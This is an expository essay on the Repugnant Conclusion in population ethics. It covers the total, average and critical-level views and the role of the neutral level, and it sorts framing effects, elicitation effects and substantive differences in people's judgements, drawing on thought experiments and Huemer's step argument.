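# Framing effects on judgements about the Repugnant Conclusion and population size, and what they mean for aggregating preferences

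## The Repugnant Conclusion and what counts as a framing effect

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will ever live and who they will be. A couple deciding whether to have another child faces such a choice, as does a government whose climate policy affects how many people the Earth can sustain. A population axiology is a theory that ranks populations of different sizes and welfare levels as better or worse. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that agreement about ordinary cases does not supply such a theory, since two people may agree that more welfare is better among the same thousand people and still disagree about whether adding a second thousand would improve things.

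The Repugnant Conclusion, the best-known problem in the field, comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. The conclusion is that for any such population, some much larger one would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit found this "very hard to accept", and Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, writes that most people share his reaction. According to *The Repugnant Conclusion* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already come close to the idea when he argued that, on utilitarian principles, a population should grow until total happiness, rather than average happiness, reaches its maximum.

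Much of the case against theories that imply the conclusion consists of that reaction, so it matters whether the reaction is stable. There is evidence that judgements about population size shift with the wording and form of the question and with how long people think before answering. If they do, it is less clear what the judgements are evidence of and how to combine many people's judgements into a single ranking.

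### One pair of populations, three rankings

Suppose a single number measures how well a whole life goes for the person living it, with positive numbers for lives worth living. Population A has 10 billion people at +100, for a total welfare of 1 trillion. Everyone in population Z is at +1. On the total view, the population with more total welfare is better, so Z is better than A if Z has more than 1 trillion people.

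The conclusion does not depend on the choice of 100 and 1. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, state it for any two positive welfare levels. However large the population at the higher level, some population at the lower level is better. Z must have more people than A multiplied by the ratio of the higher level to the lower. At +0.1 per person, Z needs more than 10 trillion people, and doubling A doubles that number. The argument puts no limit on the size of Z, so on the total view some Z is always large enough to be better than A.

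The average view ranks populations by welfare per person. It puts A at 100 and Z at 1, so it ranks A above Z however many people Z contains. Critical-level views, a third family of theories, still add up welfare, but they hold that an extra person makes a population better only if her welfare is above some fixed positive level, and worse if it is below that level.

Let N be the number of people who ever live, w their average lifetime welfare, and c the critical level. The value V of a population is then:

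- total view: V = N × w
- average view: V = w
- critical-level view: V = N × (w − c)

The third formula subtracts c from each person's welfare and adds up the results. When c is zero, it equals the first formula, so Tarsney and Thomas treat the total view as a special case of the critical-level view. N includes everyone in the history of the world, past and future. All three formulas assume that the populations do not differ in other ways that might matter, such as whether people get what they deserve.

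With a critical level of 5 and 2 trillion people in Z, each person in A contributes 95, for a total value of 950 billion. Each person in Z contributes −4, for a total of −8 trillion, and enlarging Z lowers its total further.

| View | A: 10 billion at +100 | Z: 2 trillion at +1 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | Z |
| Average | 100 | 1 | A |
| Critical level of 5 | 950 billion | −8 trillion | A |

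Two of the three views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but have other problems. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a problem with the average view using a world of ten extremely unhappy people, to which someone adds an eleventh who is slightly less unhappy. If the ten are each at −100 and the newcomer is at −90, the average rises to about −99.1. The average view therefore counts the change as an improvement, although the only difference is that one more person suffers.

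On the critical-level view, adding lives that are worth living but below the critical level makes a population worse. With a critical level of 5, adding one person at −10 lowers the population's value by 15, while adding four people at +1 lowers it by 16. The view therefore implies that it is better to add the one miserable life than the four lives worth living. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion, and Greaves shows that the average view implies it too. Lowering the critical level makes the result less shocking but brings back something close to Parfit's conclusion. Even at a level of 5, a little more than 950 billion people at +6 would be better than A. How bad that is depends on how good a life at +6 is.

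Other views have their own drawbacks, and theorists have proved that no theory of value can satisfy all the conditions on certain short lists of attractive conditions. Parfit also reached the Repugnant Conclusion through a series of small steps that each look harmless on their own.

### The neutral level

The neutral level is the welfare level at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person who lives it, and theorists usually set it at zero. The total view cannot rank populations of different sizes until someone fixes this level. Raising it by some amount subtracts that amount from every life, which lowers the total more for a large population than for a small one and can reverse their ranking. If the populations are the same size, both totals fall equally and the ranking stays the same.

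Suppose whoever assigned the numbers above put the zero 2 points too low. Correcting the mistake lowers everyone in A from 100 to 98, for a total of 980 billion. It lowers all 2 trillion people in Z from +1 to −1, for a total of −2 trillion. On the total view, A is now far better than Z, though nobody's life has changed.

The critical-level formula uses the same subtraction to answer a different question. A review of John Broome's *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two levels, both of which Broome calls "neutral". The first is the level of well-being at which it is neither better nor worse for you to go on living, and Broome builds his zero from it. The second is the level of lifetime well-being at which adding a person leaves the population neither better nor worse. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, call the second a critical level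 and stress that it need not coincide with the level of a neutral life. There may also be several critical levels, or none. As Bykvist (2007) notes, Broome places the second level above the first, whereas a classical total utilitarian would let them coincide. If the critical level is 5, adding a life at +1 makes the world worse even though that life is good for the person who has it.

Moving the zero doesn't change the average view's ranking, since it lowers both averages equally and A stays ahead. But the objections to the average view still depend on where the zero is. The view counts the eleventh person's arrival as an improvement, which looks absurd only because −90 is below the neutral level. If the eleven lives had been worth living, the case would have lost most of its force. Similarly, if the lives in Z, at +1, were rather good, few people would call the total view's verdict repugnant.

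Locating the neutral level on a real scale is hard. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, discusses where it might fall on the common 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction. A neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of the many people who report less than 5 is bad. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. The total well-being of a billion people who report a 4 is +4 billion if the neutral point is 0 and −1 billion if it is 5.

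The same difficulty arises in experiments. Caviola and colleagues describe a study by Starmans and Bloom in which most participants preferred one person at happiness level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. This preference would count against the total view if the raw numbers could simply be added, since the totals would be 5 and 15. But the scale ran from "very sad" to "very happy". If participants took level 1 to be a life worse than nothing, their choice is consistent with both the total view and the average view.

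### Judging outcomes and judging actions

The Repugnant Conclusion is an axiological judgement, meaning a judgement about which outcome is better, not about what anyone ought to do. Many moral theories limit the pursuit of the best outcome by forbidding certain means or by letting people give extra weight to their own projects. Someone who accepts such limits can hold that the world would be better with one more happy child in it and still deny that any couple has a duty to have that child. They can also accept the total view's ranking of Z over A without supporting any policy to increase the population.

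The Repugnant Conclusion is also a problem for non-utilitarians. Theories with strong prohibitions usually still leave some room for making the world better when no prohibition applies. Anyone who grants that welfare matters at all, other things being equal, needs a view on how A and Z compare.

This distinction affects how we should interpret people's answers. In a small pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues discuss, fourteen participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All fourteen refused to press it. Asked how much pleasure would change their minds, none named less than 800 minutes. This may mean that people think suffering matters far more than happiness. It may equally mean that they object to hurting one person for another's benefit, however large the benefit.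 Caviola and colleagues note that the study measured what people would be willing to do, whereas they were asking which state of the world is better.

### Framing effects, elicitation effects and substantive differences

The standard example of a framing effect concerns a choice between public health programmes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under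 the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

Saving 200 of 600 and letting 400 of 600 die are the same outcome. If the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently under the other wording. In *The Online Laboratory*, Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) repeated the experiment with 213 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of those given the first wording, 69 per cent chose the certain option, compared with 41 per cent of those given the second. The gap was smaller than in the original experiment, but the majority preference again reversed.

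Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. When the options are described in terms of lives "saved", people compare them with everyone dying. The first 200 lives saved then count for more than a third of the value of saving 600, so the certain option looks attractive. When the options are described in terms of how many "die", people compare them with nobody dying. The first 400 deaths then count for more than two-thirds of the badness of 600, so the gamble looks better.

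This is an inconsistency, and not just two opinions, because it violates a principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call invariance. Two descriptions that a person would, on reflection, regard as describing the same problem should lead her to the same choice, even when she has not reflected. People do seem to hold themselves to consistency when they can see what it requires. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 respondents faced two decisions side by side, and 73 per cent picked a pair of gambles that together gave a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Another pair would have given them the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When the researchers showed another 86 people the gambles already combined, all of them chose the better pair.

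Experts can also be subject to framing effects. The same article reports a study of lung cancer treatments in which 18 per cent of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when they read survival rates, and 44 per cent did when they read the equivalent death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

A framing effect is a change in judgement that comes from describing the same options differently. A possible example in population ethics comes from Venkatesh, who restates Parfit's claim with "lives of very low positive welfare" in place of people whose lives are "barely worth living", and calls the differences between the versions "presentational, not substantive". Someone who rejected Parfit's version but accepted Venkatesh's, while agreeing that the two mean the same, would show a framing effect. But Venkatesh also replaces "imaginable" with "possible". As he observes,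 if nobody can imagine so large a population, Parfit's sentence is strictly false and the new one may still be true. A clean test would therefore change only the phrase about welfare.

An elicitation effect is a change in judgement that comes from how the researcher obtains the answer. The options and their description stay the same, but the researcher varies the order of the questions, the response scale, the time allowed, or whether people rate the options or choose between them. Caviola and colleagues found such an effect when prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the greater total welfare.

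A substantive difference is a difference between two questions that a consistent theory could treat as morally relevant. "Is the world better with an extra happy child in it?" and "Ought this couple to have the child?" differ in this way, so someone can consistently say yes to the first and no to the second. Other substantive differences are harder to spot because they matter on one theory but not on another. If ten people at +50 are added to a world, the total view counts this as an improvement of 500 whatever the existing population. On the average view, adding them improves a world whose average is 20 and worsens one whose average is 100. A researcher who varied the existing population and called the resulting change of answer a framing effect would be assuming that the average view is false. To avoid such assumptions, the definition covers differences that matter on any consistent theory,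 including theories with few defenders.

We can use this test to sort the evidence on judgements of population size. Framing effects and elicitation effects are clear evidence of instability, because the same person would give different answers to the same question. Different answers to substantively different questions are not, since a stable view could produce both. Cases are harder to classify when a new description also supplies information. "Barely worth living" leaves out much of what a life contains, so if a fuller account changes a reader's mind, the wording may have swayed her or she may have learned what she was judging.

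## Redescribing the lives: evidence from thought experiments

When Parfit introduced the conclusion, he noted that a life can be barely worth living in more than one way. The people in Z might spend every day slightly above the neutral level, or they might swing between ecstasies and agonies that almost cancel out. He asked readers to picture the uniform version. Other philosophers have since described the lives in Z differently, and some report that the conclusion then no longer seems repugnant.

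### Different lives with the same total

Venkatesh describes six kinds of life that could make up Z. The table applies his descriptions to the welfare levels used so far, +100 in A and +1 in Z. It assumes that lives in A last 80 years and that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in its parts.

| Kind of life | How it reaches +1 | What it shares with a life in A |
|---|---|---|
| Drab | about +0.01 a year for 80 years, with no highs or lows | none of the best things |
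| Short-lived | the same welfare per year as in A, for under ten months | everything, but briefly |
| Roller-coaster | good things worth +100, with suffering worth −99 scattered among them | all the good things |
| Job | a life in A, then a bad period worth −99 | all the good things, at the start |
| Cinderella | a bad period worth −99, then a life in A | all the good things, at the end |
| Chronically irritated | a life in A with a constant pain that takes away 99 | all the same activities, each less enjoyable |

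Venkatesh reaches the chronically irritated lives in small steps. Everyone in A has a painful illness, but a drug in the water supply removes the pain without side effects. Someone then repeatedly lowers the dose a little and enlarges the population, until each life is only just good. The people in this version of Z have the same friendships, art and work as the people in A.

Drab lives are harder to picture. An ordinary person with no pleasures beyond what Parfit called "muzak and potatoes" would be bored, which would be bad for them. Parfit therefore had to stipulate that people in drab Z have a different psychology from ours. Venkatesh suspects that readers who try to imagine such lives end up imagining worse ones.

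On the total view, all six kinds of life are interchangeable, since each is worth +1. But perfectionists give special weight to the best things in life, such as art, love and great achievements, which drab lives lack entirely. A perfectionist can consistently rank an enormous population of Cinderella lives above A while refusing to rank any number of drab lives above A. The choice between these descriptions is therefore substantive, even though the welfare totals match.

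It also affects what someone must accept if they accept Parfit's sentence. The sentence requires only that *some* larger population of barely good lives would be better than A, and a population of Cinderella lives would be enough to make that true. Venkatesh distinguishes this from the stronger claim that barely good lives of *any* kind would be better than A if there were enough of them. Someone who recoils at drab Z has a reason to reject only the stronger claim. But the total view implies the stronger claim too, so a firm judgement that no number of drab lives is better than A would refute the total view, even though it is consistent with Parfit's sentence.

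Venkatesh goes further and argues that perfectionism supports Parfit's sentence. A vast population of Cinderella lives would contain more art and friendship than A, and probably better art, since artists build on one another's work. He argues that the words "other things being equal" allow this difference in art, because they exclude only differences unconnected with the size and welfare of the two populations, and more people with full lives will inevitably make more art.

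### Grace's poll

In *Is it repugnant?*, Katja Grace presented readers with a version of roller-coaster Z. She described an enormous, rich civilisation whose members achieve most of their ambitions and feel elation and deep contentment. They also suffer from depression, jealousy, fear of death and excruciating migraines, so the good in each life only just outweighs the bad. The alternative was a short future in which a smaller population lives in idle bliss on saved-up resources. Grace asked how crazy it would be to prefer a large enough civilisation of the first kind, compared with accepting the usual Repugnant Conclusion.

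She reports that 21 per cent thought the two about equally crazy. Everyone else who made the comparison found her version much easier to accept, and 57 per cent called it quite sensible or better.

Fewer than 4 per cent of the people who looked at the post voted, and Grace said these voters might be unusual. They chose to take part, and they judged her version by comparing it directly with Parfit's. We can therefore infer almost nothing about people in general from the percentages. They do show that some people find a population with a tiny surplus per life much more acceptable once they are told what the lives contain.

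The poll cannot show which part of the description made the difference. Grace gave people's lives highs and lows, stretched the civilisation over a long future, and filled it with successful, respected people, and she offered each change as a possible explanation. She also turned the flourishing people of Parfit's A into idlers whom nobody could make productive, which gives a reader who values achievement good reason to think less of that population. All four changes are substantive and were made together, so even a large random sample would have left the cause unclear.

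### Changing only the words

Changing the wording without changing the lives that readers imagine is surprisingly hard. If a writer drops "barely" and says that the people in Z have lives "worth living", the description is true of Z, but it is just as true of a population at +60. A reader who then judges Z more favourably may have pictured better lives, and so judged a different population. Her change of mind is a framing effect only if she understood that the welfare level was the same both times. Venkatesh's rewording, "very low positive welfare", avoids this problem.

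Parfit's own phrase is ambiguous too. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, distinguishes a global reading, on which a life as a whole is slightly better than neutral, from a local reading, on which each day is slightly better than neutral. On the local reading, the small daily surplus adds up over the roughly 29,000 days of an eighty-year life, so the life may be much better than neutral. On the global reading, Z could consist of what Petersen calls "beep-lives", which are neutral throughout except for one good moment. Two readers can therefore disagree about the same sentence because they have substantively different populations in mind.

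### Lives like ours

Some philosophers think that readers go wrong in a predictable direction. Ryberg (1996), in *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?*, complained that few people had asked whether the conclusion deserves its name, and suggested that it is acceptable after all. He and the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö think we underrate lives that are barely worth living. Their argument against the usual reaction runs roughly as follows:

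1. People who find Z repugnant are reacting to the lives they imagine in it.
2. When they hear that a life is barely worth living, they tend to imagine one that is not worth living.
3. The total view also ranks a population of lives not worth living below A.
4. Their reaction is therefore no evidence against the total view.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, explains how the mistake could arise. Any realistic life mixes many kinds of goods and bads, and we have no reliable way of weighing them, so we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at +2. An error this small can reverse the total view's ranking, as a misplaced zero can. Caviola and colleagues later found that participants misread level 0 even when it was explained to them.

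Tännsjö makes the bolder claim that affluent people in developed countries have lives barely worth living. If he is right, people in Z live about as well as his readers, and it is hard to see what is repugnant about Z. Petersen cites Nils Holtug's obvious reply that his own life could be significantly worse and still be worth living. Petersen adds the case of a man who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis. He takes up chess and darts, but they do not come close to making up for the loss. If his life had been barely worth living before the accident, it would not be worth living now, a conclusion few people would accept.

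Tännsjö answers that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives had, in time, become as good as before. Petersen replies that people he spoke to while teaching philosophy at a day centre for people with mental illness said their lives were much worse than before they fell ill but still worth living. Both samples are small and informal, but Petersen needs to show only that some privileged lives are well above zero, and his examples make that plausible.

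Holtug and Gustaf Arrhenius object instead that the Repugnant Conclusion compares Z with A, so showing that Z resembles our world addresses only half of the comparison. Arrhenius supposes that everyone alive today has a life barely worth living, and asks whether it would be better for the population to grow enormously at that level or to stay the same size while everyone's welfare becomes very high. He thinks the second is obviously better. Petersen disagrees, and compares giving your 70-year-old father a drug that would bring him fifty very happy years with having a child whose life would be as good as yours. But that example is about what someone should do for their own family, and their answer may not show which outcome they think is better.

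Tännsjö also argues, on Petersen's reconstruction, that if our lives are like those in Z, we cannot imagine lives in A and so cannot say that A is better. Arrhenius and Petersen reply that a moral principle can be tested on any logically possible case, whether or not we can picture it vividly.

A more modest argument does not depend on where ordinary lives fall. We can learn little from the Repugnant Conclusion unless we have a reasonably clear idea of a minimally good life, and arguably we do not. The economist Partha Dasgupta and the philosopher Clark Wolf suggest asking whether it would be all right to create a person with a given life, considering only that person's welfare. They think this test sets the standard for a minimally good life fairly high, and in Wolf's view high enough that the conclusion is no longer repugnant. Yet someone could reasonably accept creating a person who will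 live on two dollars a day with little schooling. The test therefore allows a wide range of answers, and Z looks repugnant if a minimally good life is at the bottom of that range but not if it is at the top.

This uncertainty would not matter if the repugnance came from giving up so much quality for quantity. We can test this by comparing A with a population of 50 million people at +10,000. Each of them would be a hundred times better off than anyone in A, but A has two hundred times as many people and twice the total welfare. Z has the same advantages over A. If the exchange itself were repugnant, preferring A to the 50 million should seem as bad as preferring Z to A, but to many people it probably does not. This supports the idea that the low level of the lives in Z accounts for much of the repugnance. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody knows what a life at +10,000 would be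 like.

Suppose someone tells a reader that the lives in Z are like her own. If her life is at +30, the description is of a much better population than Z, and she ought to reconsider. If her life is at +1, she has learned that her picture of Z was wrong. Neither change of mind is a framing effect. There would be a framing effect if she already believed her own life was at +1 and still gave different answers to the two descriptions.

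### Numbers too large to picture

John Broome and Huemer think the size of Z causes trouble of its own. Their argument can be put like this:

1. To judge Z intuitively, we need to appreciate how many people it contains.
2. Beyond a certain size, all large numbers affect the imagination in much the same way.
3. Our intuitions will therefore give Z little credit for its extra people, whether or not the extra people matter.
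4. So the intuition that A is better is not good evidence that it is.

Huemer adds that people underestimate how much small quantities can build up. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, though most people would guess less than a hundred feet. He also cites a study in which people were more willing to wear seat belts when psychologists told them their risk of injury over a lifetime instead of per trip. If we make the same mistake with tiny amounts of welfare, we will undervalue Z.

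Repugnant cases need not involve large numbers, however. On the total view, 150 people at +1 are better than one person at +100, and 150 people are easy enough to imagine. Jacobsson (2019), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, a bachelor's thesis from Lund University, suggests that Broome would struggle with small cases like this. On Jacobsson's account, Johan Gustafsson avoids the problem by blaming extreme trade-offs instead of large numbers. Even in the small case, we have to weigh lives a hundred times worse against a population 150 times larger. Gustafsson's chapter *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion* (2022) is on the same topic.

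Jacobsson objects that Gustafsson then has to explain why our judgements are so systematic. If extreme trade-offs only made intuition less precise, we might expect mistakes in both directions, with some people overvaluing Z. Huemer's point about small quantities would explain a consistent lean towards A, but going from seat belts to the value of whole lives is a large extrapolation.

Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, finds the case against these intuitions unconvincing, including the more empirical arguments by Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton. He considers evidence that what people say they would pay for a benefit depends only weakly on its size, and that people become less sensitive to each further life lost or saved. Such findings suggest that our feelings do not grow in proportion to the numbers. But someone who prefers A may understand that Z can be as large as we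 like and believe that no size would be enough, without relying on a feeling about 2 trillion people. Her belief could still be wrong, but not because she failed to picture a particular number.

Even if the sceptics are right, their argument only removes a reason for ranking A above Z. Ranking Z above A would require a separate argument.

Another source of error is to imagine living in each population and ask which we would prefer, because that question leaves out the number of people. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, adds that if we chose A we would probably not exist. Suppose you have an equal chance of being any of 2 trillion possible people. All of them exist if you choose Z, so you get +1 for certain. Only 10 billion exist if you choose A, so you have a 0.5 per cent chance of +100, worth +0.5 on average. The answer now agrees with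 the total view, but only because the calculation counts non-existence as zero and ranks gambles by their average result. Adding the lottery therefore changes the question substantively, since someone who rejects the total view need not accept either assumption.

### One person instead of trillions

We can also compare a short, splendid life with a very long, drab one for the same person. Huemer discusses Stuart Rachels's intuition that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer doesn't share it, and he observes that people's intuitions seem to change when the ecstasy lasts only one second and the mild pleasure lasts a thousand years. Most would then choose the thousand years.

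A thousand years of mild pleasure lasts about 32 billion times as long as one second of ecstasy. At the same ratio, fifty years of ecstasy would be compared with about 1.6 trillion years of mild pleasure. If the value of pleasure is simply its intensity multiplied by its duration, both comparisons must have the same answer. Huemer argues that people's answers change because we can grasp a second and a thousand years far better than trillions of years. But a consistent theory could also say that fifty years of ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure and one second is not. On that theory the two comparisons differ in substance, so the change in people's answers fits both explanations.

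The one-person case has been used to work out what people dislike about Parfit's case. In an online discussion that Bradshaw (2021) opened with *Why do you find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant?*, one participant said that the two cases produce the same kind of intuition. If so, the problem with Z cannot be that it sacrifices some people for others, because the one-person case involves nobody else. Another participant replied that common-sense ethics treats trade-offs within a life differently from trade-offs between people. Someone may also want to live much longer, in which case the longer life may not be worse for her. Replacing many people with one therefore changes the case substantively, even if both versions feel alike.

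### Must the intuition survive every example?

Tännsjö's 2020 paper introduces a general test for the intuition, which he calls the principle of unrestricted instantiation. His argument is:

1. The Repugnant Conclusion is a general claim that does not depend on any particular idea of what makes lives go well.
2. Its repugnance is evidence against total views only if it remains whichever examples of A and Z we choose.
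3. In some examples it disappears.
4. So it is not evidence against total views as such.

In one of Tännsjö's examples, A consists of ten billion blue whales. They live for eighty years, never hungry or worried and never fully unconscious, and each ends up with +1,000 units of happiness. Z consists of vast numbers of ordinary humans who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third anxious or grieving, and a third quite happy, and each ends up with +1. In another example, the people in A live much as people do in Z, but for many hundreds of years. Tännsjö doubts that A is obviously better in either case.

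These examples change much more than the numbers. Someone who prefers the human beings may value human relationships or achievements, or may not believe that a whale's contentment is worth a thousand times as much as a human life. The whale example makes a substantive change if anything besides happiness matters, and the longevity example does if it matters how welfare is spread over a life. The intuition unsurprisingly varies, and this variation need not make it unreliable.

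Requiring the intuition to survive every example is also logically problematic, because the total view applies to all possible populations and a single clear counterexample would refute it. Tännsjö concedes that one population A that no Z could improve on would make the Repugnant Conclusion false. He replies that the repugnance was supposed to belong to the abstract claim, so an objection that depends on special features of an example is a different objection. He may be right, but that different objection can still be a good one. A critic who finds only drab Z repugnant can drop the abstract claim and argue from drab Z alone.

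Parfit moved in this direction in his later work, when he imagined a Z in which everyone enjoys one of the best experiences or activities once in their life and the rest is muzak and potatoes. He still found it hard to believe that this Z would be better than A, but thought the belief "less repugnant". Tännsjö thinks Parfit should have said that it was not repugnant at all. But Parfit's answer suggests that the loss of the best things explained part of his reaction and the low welfare of each life explained the rest.

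### Parfit's imprecise comparisons

In 2016 Parfit proposed a way to rank A above Z that relies on these differences in quality. Fanciullo explains it in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* using a sequence of populations from A to Z, each larger than the one before and with slightly worse lives. Suppose that enough lives like those in A are better than any number of lives like those in Z. If all comparisons are precise, the sequence must contain two neighbouring populations where enough lives like those in the first are better than any number of lives like those in the second. That is hard to believe, because the lives in the two populations are almost identical.

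Parfit replied that populations with lives of different quality are only imprecisely comparable. For example, being a writer may be neither better nor worse than being a banker, and a little more success as a writer may not change that. The more successful writing career is still better than the less successful one, even though it is not better than banking and banking is not better than the less successful writing career. In the same way, A may not be better than B, nor B better than C, and so on down to Z, although A is better than Z. Parfit does not have to deny that "better than" is transitive, only that "not better than" is.

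Fanciullo objects that this works only if the lives differ in quality. In a sequence leading to short-lived Z, every life is as good while it lasts as a life in A, and the populations differ only in how long people live and how many there are. Differences in length are precise, so each population is better than the last if it contains more total time at A's quality. Parfit's view therefore implies that enough short lives would be better than A. Parfit had suggested lives of an hour, but Fanciullo thinks they would have to be shorter, perhaps a minute. Eighty years contains about 42 million minutes, so Z would need more than about 420 quadrillion people to be better than A. Parfit found short-lived Z considerably less repugnant than drab Z, but Fanciullo argues that a revised version of the example leads to a conclusion almost identical to the original Repugnant Conclusion.

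The imprecision view also gives a consistent reason to judge drab Z and short-lived Z differently, so the difference between them is substantive. Anyone who accepts that reason has to accept that a few more than 420 quadrillion one-minute lives would be better than ten billion eighty-year lives.

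## Accepting the steps and rejecting the conclusion: evidence from proofs

It is possible to lead someone from A to Z without redescribing anybody's life, by placing one more population between the two and asking about each step. Parfit devised the first argument of this kind. Huemer gives a shorter version with three premises:

- Dominance addition: making everyone in a population better off, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, makes the population better.
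- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations have the same members, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better.
- Transitivity: if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

All three concern welfare only. Huemer assumes that the populations match in freedom, knowledge, justice and anything else that might matter.

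### From A to Z in two steps

The table adds an intermediate population, A+, to the A and Z used so far.

| Population | Members | Total | Average | Value with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at +100 | 1 trillion | 100 | 950 billion |
| A+ | 10 billion at +101 and 1.99 trillion at +0.4 | 1.806 trillion | 0.903 | −8.194 trillion |
| Z | 2 trillion at +1 | 2 trillion | 1 | −8 trillion |

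Moving from A to A+ gives each of the original 10 billion people one more point and adds 1.99 trillion people whose lives are slightly worth living. Dominance addition implies that A+ is better than A.

A+ and Z have the same 2 trillion members. In the move to Z, the best-off people drop from 101 to 1 and lose 1 trillion points between them. Everyone else rises from 0.4 to 1, a combined gain of 1.194 trillion. The total and the average both go up and everyone ends up equally well off, so by non-anti-egalitarianism Z is better than A+. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

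The argument works for any number of people n at any high level h, and for any low positive level e. We raise the n people by one point, add N people at half of e, and then put everyone at e. The last move increases the total whenever N is greater than 2n(h + 1 − e)/e, and N can be as large as we like. Huemer adds that, with a suitable A+, the same reasoning applies even if Z's total is only slightly greater than A's. He therefore thinks the premises support the total view itself.

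Opponents of the conclusion most often reject dominance addition. As the table shows, the average view and the critical-level view both rank A+ far below A, though they rank Z above A+. Huemer defends the premise by pointing out that everyone in A+ has a selfish reason to be glad of it, because the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. Even philosophers who refuse to count benefits to people who would otherwise not exist should favour A+, because the original people gain. A defender of a critical level can reply that adding lives at +0.4 still makes the world worse.

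Someone who rejects non-anti-egalitarianism on grounds of equality must think that equality is bad in itself, and almost nobody thinks that. But the second step also removes every excellent life, and a perfectionist could object to that loss without objecting to equality. Huemer's restriction to welfare answers this objection only if excellent and drab lives contain the same kind of welfare, so that enough welfare in drab lives can outweigh the welfare in excellent ones.

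Huemer has two arguments for transitivity. In the first, someone prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p. If she has p, she will pay a little to exchange it for r, then a little more to exchange r for q, and more again to exchange q for p. She ends up with p again and less money. This assumes that it is always rational to choose the better of two options, which a few philosophers question. The second argument doesn't involve choice. Suppose there are four unrelated things, and p is better than q, q is better than r, r is better than s, and s is better than p. Then p and r together are better than q and s together, since p is better than q and r is better than s. But q is better than r and s is better than p, so q and s together are also better than p and r together, which is a contradiction.

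### Opposite verdicts on the same pair

Suppose an interviewer describes A and Z to a woman and asks which is better, and she says A. A second interviewer asks her whether A+ is better than A and whether Z is better than A+, and she says yes to both. She also accepts transitivity, so he records that she ranks Z above A. The two interviewers have recorded opposite rankings of the same two populations, though both described A and Z in the same words and she never changed her mind.

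The woman has answered three different questions, so this is not a framing effect. She might give the same three answers under any wording and after any amount of thought, but they cannot all be true if transitivity holds. Conversely, someone whose answers change with the wording might still give answers that are consistent with one another each time she is asked.

If the second interviewer then asked her directly about A and Z and she now chose Z, her judgement would have changed. That would be an elicitation effect, caused by the order of the questions. But the earlier questions may have shown her an argument she had not noticed, in which case she changed her mind for a reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether people in this position give up the principle or the verdict on the case. Even if every member of a group is consistent, the group can accept each premise and reject the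 conclusion, because each majority may be made up of different people.

Huemer accepts that it can be rational to reject an argument without knowing what is wrong with it. We know that things move, whatever we make of Zeno's paradoxes. He proposes five signs that an intuition is the thing to revise:

- it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions;
- there is a plausible account of how people could have come to hold it by mistake;
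- more than one independent argument counts against it;
- it has little support from other intuitions or from theory;
- the opposite view has a natural theoretical explanation.

He thinks the preference for A shows all five signs. But the first sign also applies to the premises, because dominance addition conflicts with the combination of the other two premises and the judgement that A is better than Z. That judgement is also firm and widely shared. The second sign depends on the alleged biases about large numbers and low welfare, which are disputed.

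### What the impossibility theorems add

So far, someone who wants to keep A above Z can do so fairly easily by rejecting dominance addition. The impossibility theorems make this harder by replacing it with weaker conditions. According to *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that any plausible ranking must imply the Repugnant Conclusion, violate non-anti-egalitarianism, or violate mere addition. Mere addition requires only that adding lives worth living, with no effect on anyone else, does not make a population worse. In 2000 Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking can meet certain other attractive conditions while avoiding both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. The Sadistic Conclusion is that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones.

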